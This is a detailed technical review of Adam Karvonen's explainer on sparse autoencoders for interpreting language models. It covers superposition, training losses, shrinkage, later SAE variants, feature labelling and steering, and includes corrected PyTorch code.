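# Adam Karvonen's "An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Interpretability"

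## What the explainer is, whom it suits and the problem it starts from

"An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Interpretability" is a short tutorial by the researcher Adam Karvonen on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for studying the inner workings of large language models (LLMs). An LLM such as OpenAI's GPT-3 turns text into long lists of numbers, puts them through many rounds of arithmetic and predicts what comes next. The model learns this arithmetic in training, and a person looking at the numbers in the middle can't tell what they mean. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One way is to train an SAE, a small second network, to split those numbers into parts, in the hope that each part matches something a person would recognise, such as a landmark or a point of grammar.

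Karvonen published the tutorial on his blog at a URL dated 11 June 2024. On 25 June he posted it to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, under a title ending in "Mechanistic Interpretability of LLMs". LessWrong's index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists it as a nine-minute read. Two months earlier he had joined MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, where he worked under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, according to his CV. He had already written two posts about the inner workings of a language model that plays chess.

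The explainer appeared during a busy period for SAE research. Anthropic had published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet in late May, and OpenAI followed within weeks with similar work on GPT-4. Karvonen acknowledges that several explanations of SAEs already existed and offers a brief one "from a different angle". He takes a programmer's approach, following one list of numbers through the SAE, giving the size of every matrix involved, and supplying short pieces of code that need little more than a model to run.

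### Whom it suits

Readers need to know what it means to multiply a list of numbers by a matrix and roughly how a neural network learns. Karvonen does not define a token or a loss function. The code is in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, but readers can follow the argument from the prose and diagrams alone.

One LessWrong reader wanted an introduction for someone with a physics background and very little machine learning, and chose Nick Jiang's *A gentle introduction to sparse autoencoders* (2024). The reader commented that Karvonen's post was "also very good, but not nearly as gentle". The same reader admired *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to popularize SAEs, but thought it far too vast for a beginner.

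That ordering seems right, because Jiang writes for technical readers who are new to interpretability. The post takes six minutes to read by LessWrong's estimate and uses one equation and no code. Much of it covers the ideas that led to SAEs, mostly from Anthropic's work, and what people might build with SAEs, such as sliders that make an image more "cat-like". Jiang is also more open than Karvonen about the chance that the whole approach is mistaken because it describes a network full of non-linear steps as a simple sum of parts.

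Google's PAIR team published a third introduction, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), more than a year later. It assumes the least background knowledge of all, and begins by explaining that a language model has an input layer, hidden layers and an output layer. On the interactive page, readers can turn up a "cats" feature (a feature is one of the parts an SAE finds) and watch the model's answer change, or search a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released. The page also shows how a second language model can label each feature, whereas Karvonen describes people looking at examples and giving a gut reaction.

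Unlike the other two, Karvonen's explainer includes code and a section on how hard it is to tell whether an SAE is any good. It is more useful to readers who expect to train an SAE or read papers that compare them, while Jiang or the PAIR page is a better starting point for anyone who wants to know why SAEs attract interest. As a next step, Karvonen recommends a notebook of exercises that Callum McDougall wrote for ARENA, a training programme. McDougall greatly expanded the exercises in October 2024, and they now range from small artificial models to loading, interpreting and training SAEs on real ones.

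There is little evidence of how many people use the post. On LessWrong it drew 30 points and no comments, compared with 289 points for the announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its readers seem to find it elsewhere. On his CV, Karvonen describes it as "now ranked ~#1 on Google", though this is his own, undated claim. One public *Mech Interp reading list*, with entries running into 2026, lists the post first under sparse autoencoders, ahead of both of Anthropic's main papers, so at least one person was still recommending it to newcomers two years after it came out.

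### The numbers inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a new list of numbers at successive points in the network. The list for one token at one point is called an activation.

Karvonen illustrates the scale with GPT-3, which has 96 layers and passes 12,288 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Researchers call this running list of numbers the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the final list contains whatever the model uses to predict the next token. Counting only the layers' outputs, that makes about 1.18 million numbers per token, none of them labeled.

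Layers also contain neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons seem like the natural place to start interpreting a model, because if one responded to dogs and another to the past tense, a person could go through them one by one and write down what each was for.

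### One neuron, four subjects

Karvonen's tutorial begins by explaining that this plan fails. His example is a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues found this neuron in a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons.

The trouble also occurs in larger models. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. Some of the other neurons may have no pattern at all, but the essay also lists several studies of image and text models that found neurons responding to unrelated things.

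Karvonen suggests that networks end up like this because the text may contain more facts and concepts than there are neurons to hold them. Models learn enormous numbers of rare facts, such as the birthplace of a particular celebrity, which may come up less than once in a billion tokens of training text. If there are too few neurons, the network has to store each fact or concept across a combination of neurons, and each neuron has to serve many concepts.

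The argument is good, but Karvonen's wording conflates polysemanticity with superposition. He describes the four-subject neuron and then writes that this "is a concept called superposition". A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, which anyone can check by looking at what makes it fire. Superposition is the hypothesis that this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues call it "one potential cause", but Karvonen treats it as established and is tentative only about why it arises. His definition, concepts "represented by combinations of neurons", is also too loose. It doesn't require more concepts than neurons, so a network that spread ten concepts over a hundred neurons would fit it.

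Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Its inputs come in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, never two at once, and each kind calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A exactly right and has to guess among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The same group had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

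Even without superposition, a network's concepts may not line up with its neurons. The network may hold few enough concepts to give each its own direction at right angles to the rest, but those directions may not match individual neurons. In that case a rotation of the activation would recover every concept, and nobody would need a tool built to find more concepts than the activation has numbers. Under superposition no such rotation exists. Using the usual kind of SAE, which has many more units than the activation has numbers, therefore assumes that the network uses superposition.

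Attributing polysemanticity to superposition is probably a reasonable bet. The *Superposition* essay offers no confirmed case of the alternatives in a real, ordinarily trained model, and guesses that superposition accounts for a substantial share of polysemanticity. The correction to Karvonen is therefore that the four-subject neuron shows that neurons are hard to read without showing why.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

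Karvonen notes that many facts are rare, or sparse, but does not explain why rarity helps a network store more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A small example shows why.

Take an activation of just two numbers and three concepts, A, B and C. Give each concept an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a concept is active, the network adds that concept's arrow to the activation. To read the concept back, it multiplies the activation by that arrow, number by number, and adds up the results.

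Suppose only A is active. The activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The negative readings are interference, which occurs because the arrows are not at right angles. A ReLU sets both to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, so the three concepts fit into two numbers without error.

When A and B are both active at full strength, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). A and B each read only 0.5, half their true strength, while C reads −1 and the ReLU removes it. If B were active at less than half the strength of A, its reading would also be negative and the ReLU would remove it too. When all three are active at full strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were active.

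So the scheme works as long as concepts are rarely active together. If each concept is active with probability *p*, independently and always at strength 1, the three-arrow scheme has an average squared error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to store two concepts perfectly at right angles and always guess the average value of the third, which gives an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The three-arrow scheme has the smaller error whenever *p* is below one third. At *p* = 0.01, its error is about 65 times smaller.

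Training can produce arrangements of this sort by itself. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a set of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, and features that were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. A version without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

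A two-dimensional example also makes the problem look worse than it is in a real model. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with 12,288 dimensions has room for a vast number of them. Facts that each turn up once in a billion tokens will also hardly ever appear together, so they will hardly ever interfere with one another. None of this shows that large language models really work this way, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would carry over.

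Karvonen makes another jump that may puzzle a newcomer. His motivating example is a neuron, but he goes on to analyse the residual stream, whose 12,288 numbers are not neurons in the same sense. No ReLU acts on them one at a time, so there is little reason for a concept to line up with any single number. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model starts from. If one scrambled the coordinates and undid the scrambling in the weights that come next, the model would behave identically. Much the same is true of the residual stream. The case for looking beyond single numbers is if anything stronger there, and superposition still makes sense because it requires only more concepts than dimensions.

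### From compression to sparsity

Karvonen approaches this problem with the sparse autoencoder, a variation on the ordinary autoencoder, which is a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. In his example, an encoder reduces 100 numbers to 50, and a decoder reconstructs the original 100 from those. The reconstruction is imperfect because 50 numbers usually cannot hold all the information in 100. To do well, the network has to learn regularities that let it represent the input with fewer numbers.

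If a language model's activation already packs many concepts into too few numbers, compressing it further will only mix them more and make it harder to read. A sparse autoencoder for a language model usually has a middle layer larger than its input, with room to give each concept its own unit. It allows only a few units to be active at once, and this restriction takes the place of compression.

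## Building and training the autoencoder

In Karvonen's procedure, a researcher first chooses one point in the language model, such as the residual stream between layers 26 and 27. The researcher then runs varied text through the model and records the activation at that point, a list of numbers, for every token. The SAE trains only on these activations, and the language model doesn't change. Each SAE works only at the point it was trained on, so covering the outputs of all 96 layers of GPT-3 takes 96 SAEs. Adding points inside the layers brings the count into the hundreds.

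The post doesn't say how much text is enough to train an SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) both used 500 million tokens. For a model the size of GPT-3, the activations from one layer would be about 6 trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at two bytes each. Producing or loading activations can easily take longer than training the SAE on them.

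### From activation to reconstruction

For an activation x, the encoder computes the feature activations f, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂ of the original length:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The two Ws are matrices, and the two bs are lists of constants called biases. Training sets all four. Row 317 of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature 317. The autoencoder computes the feature's score by multiplying this vector by x, number by number, adding up the results, and adding a bias. The ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and the result is the feature's activation. Column 317 of W_dec is the same feature's decoder vector. The reconstruction is the sum of all the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus b_dec.

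The three arrows in the earlier two-dimensional example form a tiny SAE in which each arrow is both an encoder and a decoder vector and all biases are zero. The readings left after the ReLU are the SAE's feature activations. In a real model, nobody knows the arrows in advance, so training has to find them.

For GPT-3, Karvonen chooses an expansion factor of 4, which gives the SAE four features for every number in the activation, or 4 × 12,288 = 49,152 features. The post's text repeatedly swaps two digits and gives 49,512, but the comments in its code have the right figure. The encoder and decoder matrices each have about 604 million entries, so the SAE has about 1.2 billion parameters. Training 96 SAEs, one for each layer, would take the total to about 116 billion parameters, two thirds as many as GPT-3 has.

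Karvonen says that typically fewer than 100 of these features, or about 0.2%, should be active on a token. The average number active per token is called L0. His figure still fits current practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives 32 to 150 as the common range for SAEs that fix the number of active features directly.

### Why a wide autoencoder needs a penalty

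The SAE's middle layer is large enough to hold a perfect copy of the input x. Karvonen warns that without a further constraint, the SAE could use the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and we would learn nothing. He is right about the danger, but the identity matrix alone would not produce a perfect copy, because the ReLU sets every negative number in x to zero.

The SAE can copy its input exactly if it stores x and −x in separate units. For the activation (1.5, −0.2), the encoder computes four scores, 1.5, −0.2, −1.5 and 0.2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving 1.5, 0, 0 and 0.2. The decoder subtracts the third from the first and the fourth from the second, which gives back (1.5, −0.2). This works for any activation because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

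This copy takes two units for every number in the activation. It would use every unit in the post's smaller example, which expands 100 numbers to 200, and half the units in the GPT-3 SAE. The biases allow a copy with only one unit per number, by adding a constant large enough to make every number positive before the ReLU and subtracting it afterward. Both copies reconstruct the activation perfectly, but each "feature" is just one of the raw numbers that nobody could interpret.

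Neither copy is sparse. With x and −x stored separately, one unit is active for every non-zero number in x, which for GPT-3 means about 12,288 units instead of fewer than 100. A cost on activity therefore discourages copying. L0 would be the natural cost, but it changes in whole steps and so gives training no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the feature activations:

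loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₉₁₅₂)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. Training minimises the average of this loss over many tokens. The L1 coefficient λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) include a test on the residual stream of a four-layer model, using SAEs with 131,072 features. Raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 33 to 9, while the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. As Karvonen points out, neither term rewards features that people can understand, so such features are a side effect of training.

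The post gives the loss function but no training loop. Anthropic used Adam, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.00005, batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and about 200,000 steps. It raised λ from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training. It also shuffled the activations and rescaled them so that a given λ would have the same effect for models of different sizes.

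Karvonen also leaves out dead features, which stop activating during training. A feature that is zero on every token gets no gradient from the loss above, so it usually stays dead. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that up to 90% of features could die without countermeasures. One of their two remedies, which Anthropic also used, was to initialize each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction. The post's code initializes the two vectors independently at random.

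### The code as printed on LessWrong

These corrections apply to the code printed on LessWrong, and the copy on Karvonen's blog may differ. The network is correct, with two PyTorch linear layers and a ReLU between them. The loss function fails with an error because its argument is spelled `l1_coeffient` but its body uses `l1_coefficient`. The bug is worse if the notebook already defines a variable called `l1_coefficient`, because the function then runs with that value and ignores the one passed to it. The code also needs `import einops`, which neither snippet includes.

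Fixing the spelling exposes an error that is harder to notice. The function averages the reconstruction error over the batch but sums the L1 term over the whole batch, so the penalty grows with the batch size. Suppose every token has a squared error of 40 and feature activations that add up to 20, and λ is 0.1. The loss should be 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 42 at any batch size. The printed function returns:

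- 42 for a batch of 1
- 168 for a batch of 64
- 8,232 for a batch of 4,096

The function effectively multiplies λ by the batch size, so a reader who used Anthropic's default λ of 5 and batch size of 4,096 would actually train with a λ of 20,480.

The last mistake is a code comment that gives the dimensions of `encoder_DF.weight` in reverse order. PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with the output dimension first, so the shape is (49,152, 12,288). The SAE still computes the right output because PyTorch transposes the matrix when it applies the layer, but the order matters when someone extracts a single feature's vector. Karvonen describes the decoder as 49,152 vectors, one per row, which is mathematically valid, but PyTorch stores them as columns. The decoder vector of feature 317 is the column `decoder_FD.weight[:, 317]`, which has 12,288 numbers. Row 317 has 49,152 numbers and holds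 every feature's weight on a single position in the activation.

### Rescaling and shrinkage

Karvonen mentions that many implementations constrain the lengths of the decoder vectors, but not why. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of length 1. It adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction and 4λ to the sparsity penalty. If we divide its encoder vector and encoder bias by 100 and multiply its decoder vector by 100, the activation falls to 0.04 and the penalty to 0.04λ. But the feature still adds the same vector to the reconstruction, and L0 doesn't change. Nothing in the post's loss prevents this rescaling, which weakens the pressure towards sparsity by shrinking the penalty.

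Bricken and colleagues prevented this rescaling by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1. Karvonen did the same in his follow-up research with Wright and colleagues, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Anthropic later let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. The feature above then adds 4 × 1 to the penalty before rescaling and 0.04 × 100 after it, so rescaling doesn't lower the penalty. The team believed this was the most important change it had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

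A version of the post's loss function with this change and the earlier corrections is short:

```python
def calculate_loss(sae, x_BD, l1_coefficient):
    x_hat_BD, f_BF = sae.forward_pass(x_BD)
    error = (x_hat_BD - x_BD).pow(2).sum(dim=-1).mean()
    lengths_F = sae.decoder_FD.weight.norm(dim=0)
    penalty = (f_BF * lengths_F).sum(dim=-1).mean()
    return error + l1_coefficient * penalty
```

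Once rescaling no longer helps, the only way to lower the penalty is to lower the activations, including those that should be high. For a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 and a true value of x on some token, training minimises (x − h)² + λh, where h is the activation. The slope with respect to h is −2(x − h) + λ, which is zero at h = x − λ/2. If that is negative, the best available value is h = 0.

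Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example where λ = 1 and a true value of 1 comes out as 0.5. The loss, squared error plus penalty, is 0 + 1 = 1 for the correct value but 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 for 0.5. With the same λ, a true value of 0.4 becomes 0 and a true value of 10 becomes 9.5. The penalty is meant to remove faint activations, but it also lowers strong ones by a fixed amount, an unwanted effect that researchers call shrinkage.

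Turning the activations back up after training only partly helps. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, froze the decoder and the choice of active features, and searched for activation values that gave better reconstructions. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these values were higher on average, as expected from the arithmetic. Using them closed only part of the gap between these SAEs and those trained without the penalty, so the penalty probably also results in worse directions or a worse choice of active features.

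### How later SAEs change the recipe

Shrinkage occurs because a single number determines both whether a feature is active and how strongly. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which Karvonen's post mentions, separates the two. A gate computes a score for each feature and switches the feature on only if the score is positive, and a second calculation sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it no longer pulls down the strengths. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the loss includes an extra term that penalizes poor reconstruction from the gate scores alone. The two calculations share their directions, so the GPT-3 SAE would gain only 98,304 parameters, though each training step takes 50% more computation. The L1 penalty remains, so the rescaling problem still needs one of the remedies above.

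Later in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues addressed shrinkage by keeping the ordinary encoder and changing the penalty, raising each activation to a power p before adding them up. Training starts at p = 1, the usual L1 penalty, and gradually lowers p to 0.2. At p = 1, the penalty for an activation of 32 is 32 times the penalty for an activation of 1. At p = 0.2 it is only twice as large, so the total penalty is much closer to a count of active features, and shrinking a strong activation reduces it less. Lowering p gradually helps because training that starts with a low p is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

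Training can also penalise the number of active features (L0) directly. Karvonen's post says researchers don't train on L0 because it isn't differentiable, but a month later Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found a way around that in *Jumping Ahead*. Their JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it stay the same, so with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.4 becomes 0 and a score of 1 stays at 1. The loss adds λ for every active feature, regardless of the size of its activation, so training no longer favours shrinkage or rescaling.

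A small change in a threshold makes no difference on most tokens, but it has a smooth average effect over many, which the method uses to train the thresholds. It estimates this effect from scores that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. If the features that are only just active improve the reconstruction by less than λ, the threshold goes up. In the original version, users could not choose L0 directly and had to try several values of λ. Some newer training runs use a target L0 instead, such as the 80 or 160 active features in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

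OpenAI's TopK SAE, described by Gao and colleagues, has no sparsity penalty. For each token it keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so users choose L0 directly. Karvonen groups TopK with methods that "modify the sparsity penalty", which is slightly wrong because TopK removes the penalty, along with the shrinkage it causes and the possibility of evading it. Features outside the top k get no training signal, so TopK adds a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Its main limitation is that every token gets exactly k features, regardless of how much there is to represent.

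Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this limit by applying it to a whole batch instead of to each token. With four tokens and k = 3, the SAE keeps the 12 highest scores in the batch, so one token may have a single active feature while another has six. One of their SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Because scores are ranked across the batch during training, a token's active features depend on which other tokens are in it. The finished SAE avoids this by using a fixed threshold instead of the ranking, which makes it a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all features.

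Another fault, called absorption, comes from sparsity itself, so removing the L1 penalty doesn't fix it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily". Both apply to the word "Lily", but training for sparsity discourages having both active. If the decoder vector for the "Lily" feature also includes the direction for female names, that feature is enough on its own, and the general feature stops responding to "Lily". Absorption tends to get worse as SAEs get larger.

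Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, including Karvonen, designed the Matryoshka SAE to try to prevent absorption (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Named after Russian nesting dolls, it puts the features in a fixed order and makes several reconstructions, the first from a small group at the front, the next from a larger group that includes the small one, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up their errors. If the feature for "Lily" is outside the small group, that group has to reconstruct the word without it, so training favors keeping the feature for female names active. The method changes the loss rather than the choice of active features, so it combines easily with BatchTopK. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in one test on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with slightly worse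 reconstruction.

### What researchers train in 2026

Barez and colleagues report that the L1 recipe is now mainly a baseline. They find that JumpReLU and TopK are the most common choices for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. For larger models, the main public SAEs are Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, which both use JumpReLU. Gemma Scope 2 adds a Matryoshka loss, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains.

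BatchTopK is popular with researchers who train their own SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE in its experiments. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with JumpReLU and with BatchTopK, both with and without the Matryoshka loss for the latter. The new method departs further from Karvonen's recipe by removing the encoder. It finds each activation's active features through repeated updates, because a single pass through an encoder may not separate overlapping features well.

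For a reader starting from Karvonen's code, BatchTopK is probably the easiest of these to adopt. The two linear layers stay as they are and the L1 term goes. Two new lines between the encoder and the decoder keep the highest scores in the batch:

```python
cutoff = f_BF.flatten().topk(k * f_BF.shape[0]).values[-1]
f_BF = f_BF * (f_BF >= cutoff)
```

The reader then chooses k instead of λ. A serious training run would also need the extra loss term for dead features, and a fixed threshold would need to replace the ranking once training ends.

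## Interpreting features and steering with them, compared with Karvonen's chess posts

A trained SAE gives us a long list of unnamed features. Karvonen illustrates what one might be with an invented example in which GPT-3 represents "Golden Retriever" as the direction [1.5, 0.2, −1.2, …] and decoder vector 317 is roughly equal to it. Feature 317 should then be active on a passage about the breed, adding that direction to the reconstruction, and stay at zero on a passage about tax law. Features can also combine, as in one of Karvonen's diagrams, where a feature for red and a feature for a sphere together make a red sphere.

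### Why the encoder and decoder vectors differ

Karvonen explains that the encoder vector detects a concept while minimising interference from others, and the decoder vector represents the concept itself. In the earlier three-arrow example, each arrow could do both jobs because the arrows pointed away from one another. The jobs can need different vectors when concepts are related, because related concepts tend to point in similar directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, found features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco locations close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

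Suppose the direction for "Golden Retriever" is (1, 0) and the direction for "Labrador" is (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder vector for Golden Retriever is also (1, 0), a passage about Labradors scores 0.6, and the ReLU leaves this false positive unchanged. A bias of −0.6 would remove it, but would also cut the score for a real Golden Retriever from 1 to 0.4. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) works better, scoring 1 on Golden Retriever and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on Labrador. The decoder vector must still be (1, 0), because the SAE has to reconstruct that direction. The cosine similarity of the encoder and decoder vectors is now 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles.

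Karvonen gives 0.5 as the median similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The figure very likely comes from Neel Nanda's late-2023 *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, which gives the same number and almost the same explanation. Nanda measured it on an SAE trained on the neurons of a one-layer model, not on a residual stream. The median excludes the roughly 60% of features that almost never activated, and Nanda reported a bug in the handling of decoder lengths that may have affected the results. Results for larger models can differ: Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report that encoder and decoder vectors are highly aligned in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2. The 0.5 figure is therefore best read as a measurement of one small SAE.

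Absorption can also lower the similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, so a low similarity isn't necessarily a sign of careful detection. If a feature for female names has stopped responding to "Lily", its encoder vector has tilted away from that name while its decoder vector still represents female names in general.

### How a feature gets its name

Training does not label feature 317 "Golden Retriever". Karvonen describes the current practice as looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and giving a "gut reaction" to what it represents. This often works well. For example, the top examples for one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature is easy to name.

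Other features take more work to interpret. Templeton and colleagues noticed one that activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. After writing new inputs to test each guess, they settled on "errors in code" rather than "typo", because the feature ignored typos in English prose but responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages and to division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They suspected that other features covered other kinds of error.

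Karvonen's account was also somewhat out of date when he published it. Bricken and colleagues had already used automated interpretation in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues used it again a few weeks before his post. In this method, a language model reads text that activates a feature and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score. When Claude 3 Opus did both steps, descriptions of 100 random SAE features scored significantly higher on average than descriptions of 100 random neurons.

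Labeling every feature in an SAE soon became more affordable. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At those rates, the 49,152 features in Karvonen's example would cost about $43 or $280. EleutherAI also found the models' explanations similar to those people wrote.

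Automating the method doesn't fix its main weakness, which is that a feature's top examples don't represent all of its activations. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. When Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, the strong ones all fitted the label well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues were not too worried, because the largest activations have the most influence on the model.

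Exceptions are harder to find. Top examples can't include a passage about Golden Retrievers that doesn't activate feature 317, and absorption produces this kind of gap. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring such gaps because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active every time.

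Top examples also don't show how a feature affects the model's output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates explanations based on a feature's inputs from those based on its outputs, and Karvonen's method uses only inputs. Liu and Deng examine outputs without running any text through the model. They multiply each feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into scores for possible next tokens, which shows the tokens that the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

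A feature passes their test if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models passed, though this share depends on cutoffs that the researchers set at the median of one layer. Even so, in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a feature that passed changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that failed. A feature that fails may still be useful, because some features mainly affect which earlier tokens the next layer draws on. Readers can't tell from a label like "text about dogs" whether feature 317 makes the model write about dogs, helps it find an earlier mention of one, or does neither.

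### Adding a vector and fixing a feature

Steering tests a feature's effect directly. A decoder vector has as many numbers as the activation, so a researcher can scale it and add it to the activation. Karvonen writes that adding vector 317 would make GPT-3 mention Golden Retrievers in every response, just as adding the bridge vector made Claude mention the bridge in every response.

This is slightly wrong about both the result and the method. Anthropic announced a 24-hour public demo in *Golden Gate Claude* and claimed that replies to "most queries" mentioned the bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

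Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing a feature's activation at a set value, which they call clamping. They split each model activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed the feature's activation in the reconstruction, and added the error back. In the paper's example, they clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest activation in the SAE's training data, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

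If f is the feature's current activation and c is the target, clamping adds (c − f) times the decoder vector, so the amount added varies from token to token. Suppose a feature's highest normal activation is 4. The table shows how strongly the feature is present after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Token where it was 0 | Token where it was 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Clamp at 40 | 40 | 40 |
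| Subtract 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Clamp at 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a large positive push the two methods differ by 10% at most, so Karvonen's simplification does little harm in the Golden Gate case. The difference matters more for someone trying to suppress a concept. Clamping at zero leaves unrelated tokens alone, while subtracting a constant pushes all of them in the opposite direction. With the SAE class from the post, the two edits are:

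```python
d = sae.decoder_FD.weight[:, 317]
added = x_BD + 40 * d
f = sae.encode(x_BD)[:, 317:318]
clamped = x_BD + (40 - f) * d
```

Either way, the scale needs tuning. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features that normally activate with it stayed unchanged. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

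### Steering against simpler methods

A simpler alternative to steering with a decoder vector needs no SAE. It takes the average activations on a few texts that show a concept and subtracts the average on a few that don't. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with SAE features on seven concepts, using only one or two texts of each kind. The simpler vectors did about as well as the features on two concepts, gender bias and agreement. On the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the SAE features steered the model usefully.

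This is weak evidence for SAEs, because the researchers picked seven cases where feature steering already worked. They also acknowledged that the simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples. On AxBench, a later benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. The two results are compatible. Someone who can say in advance what the model should do, and can supply examples, probably doesn't need an SAE to steer it.

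Part of the problem may be how people choose features. Liu and Deng found that many features in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B align with particular input tokens, and almost none with particular output tokens. A researcher who picks an early feature because its top examples mention dogs may have found one that detects dogs well but does little to make the model write about them. This would be a reason to choose steering features by their effects on the output, though it's unclear whether features chosen that way would beat the baselines.

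### The same arithmetic on a chessboard

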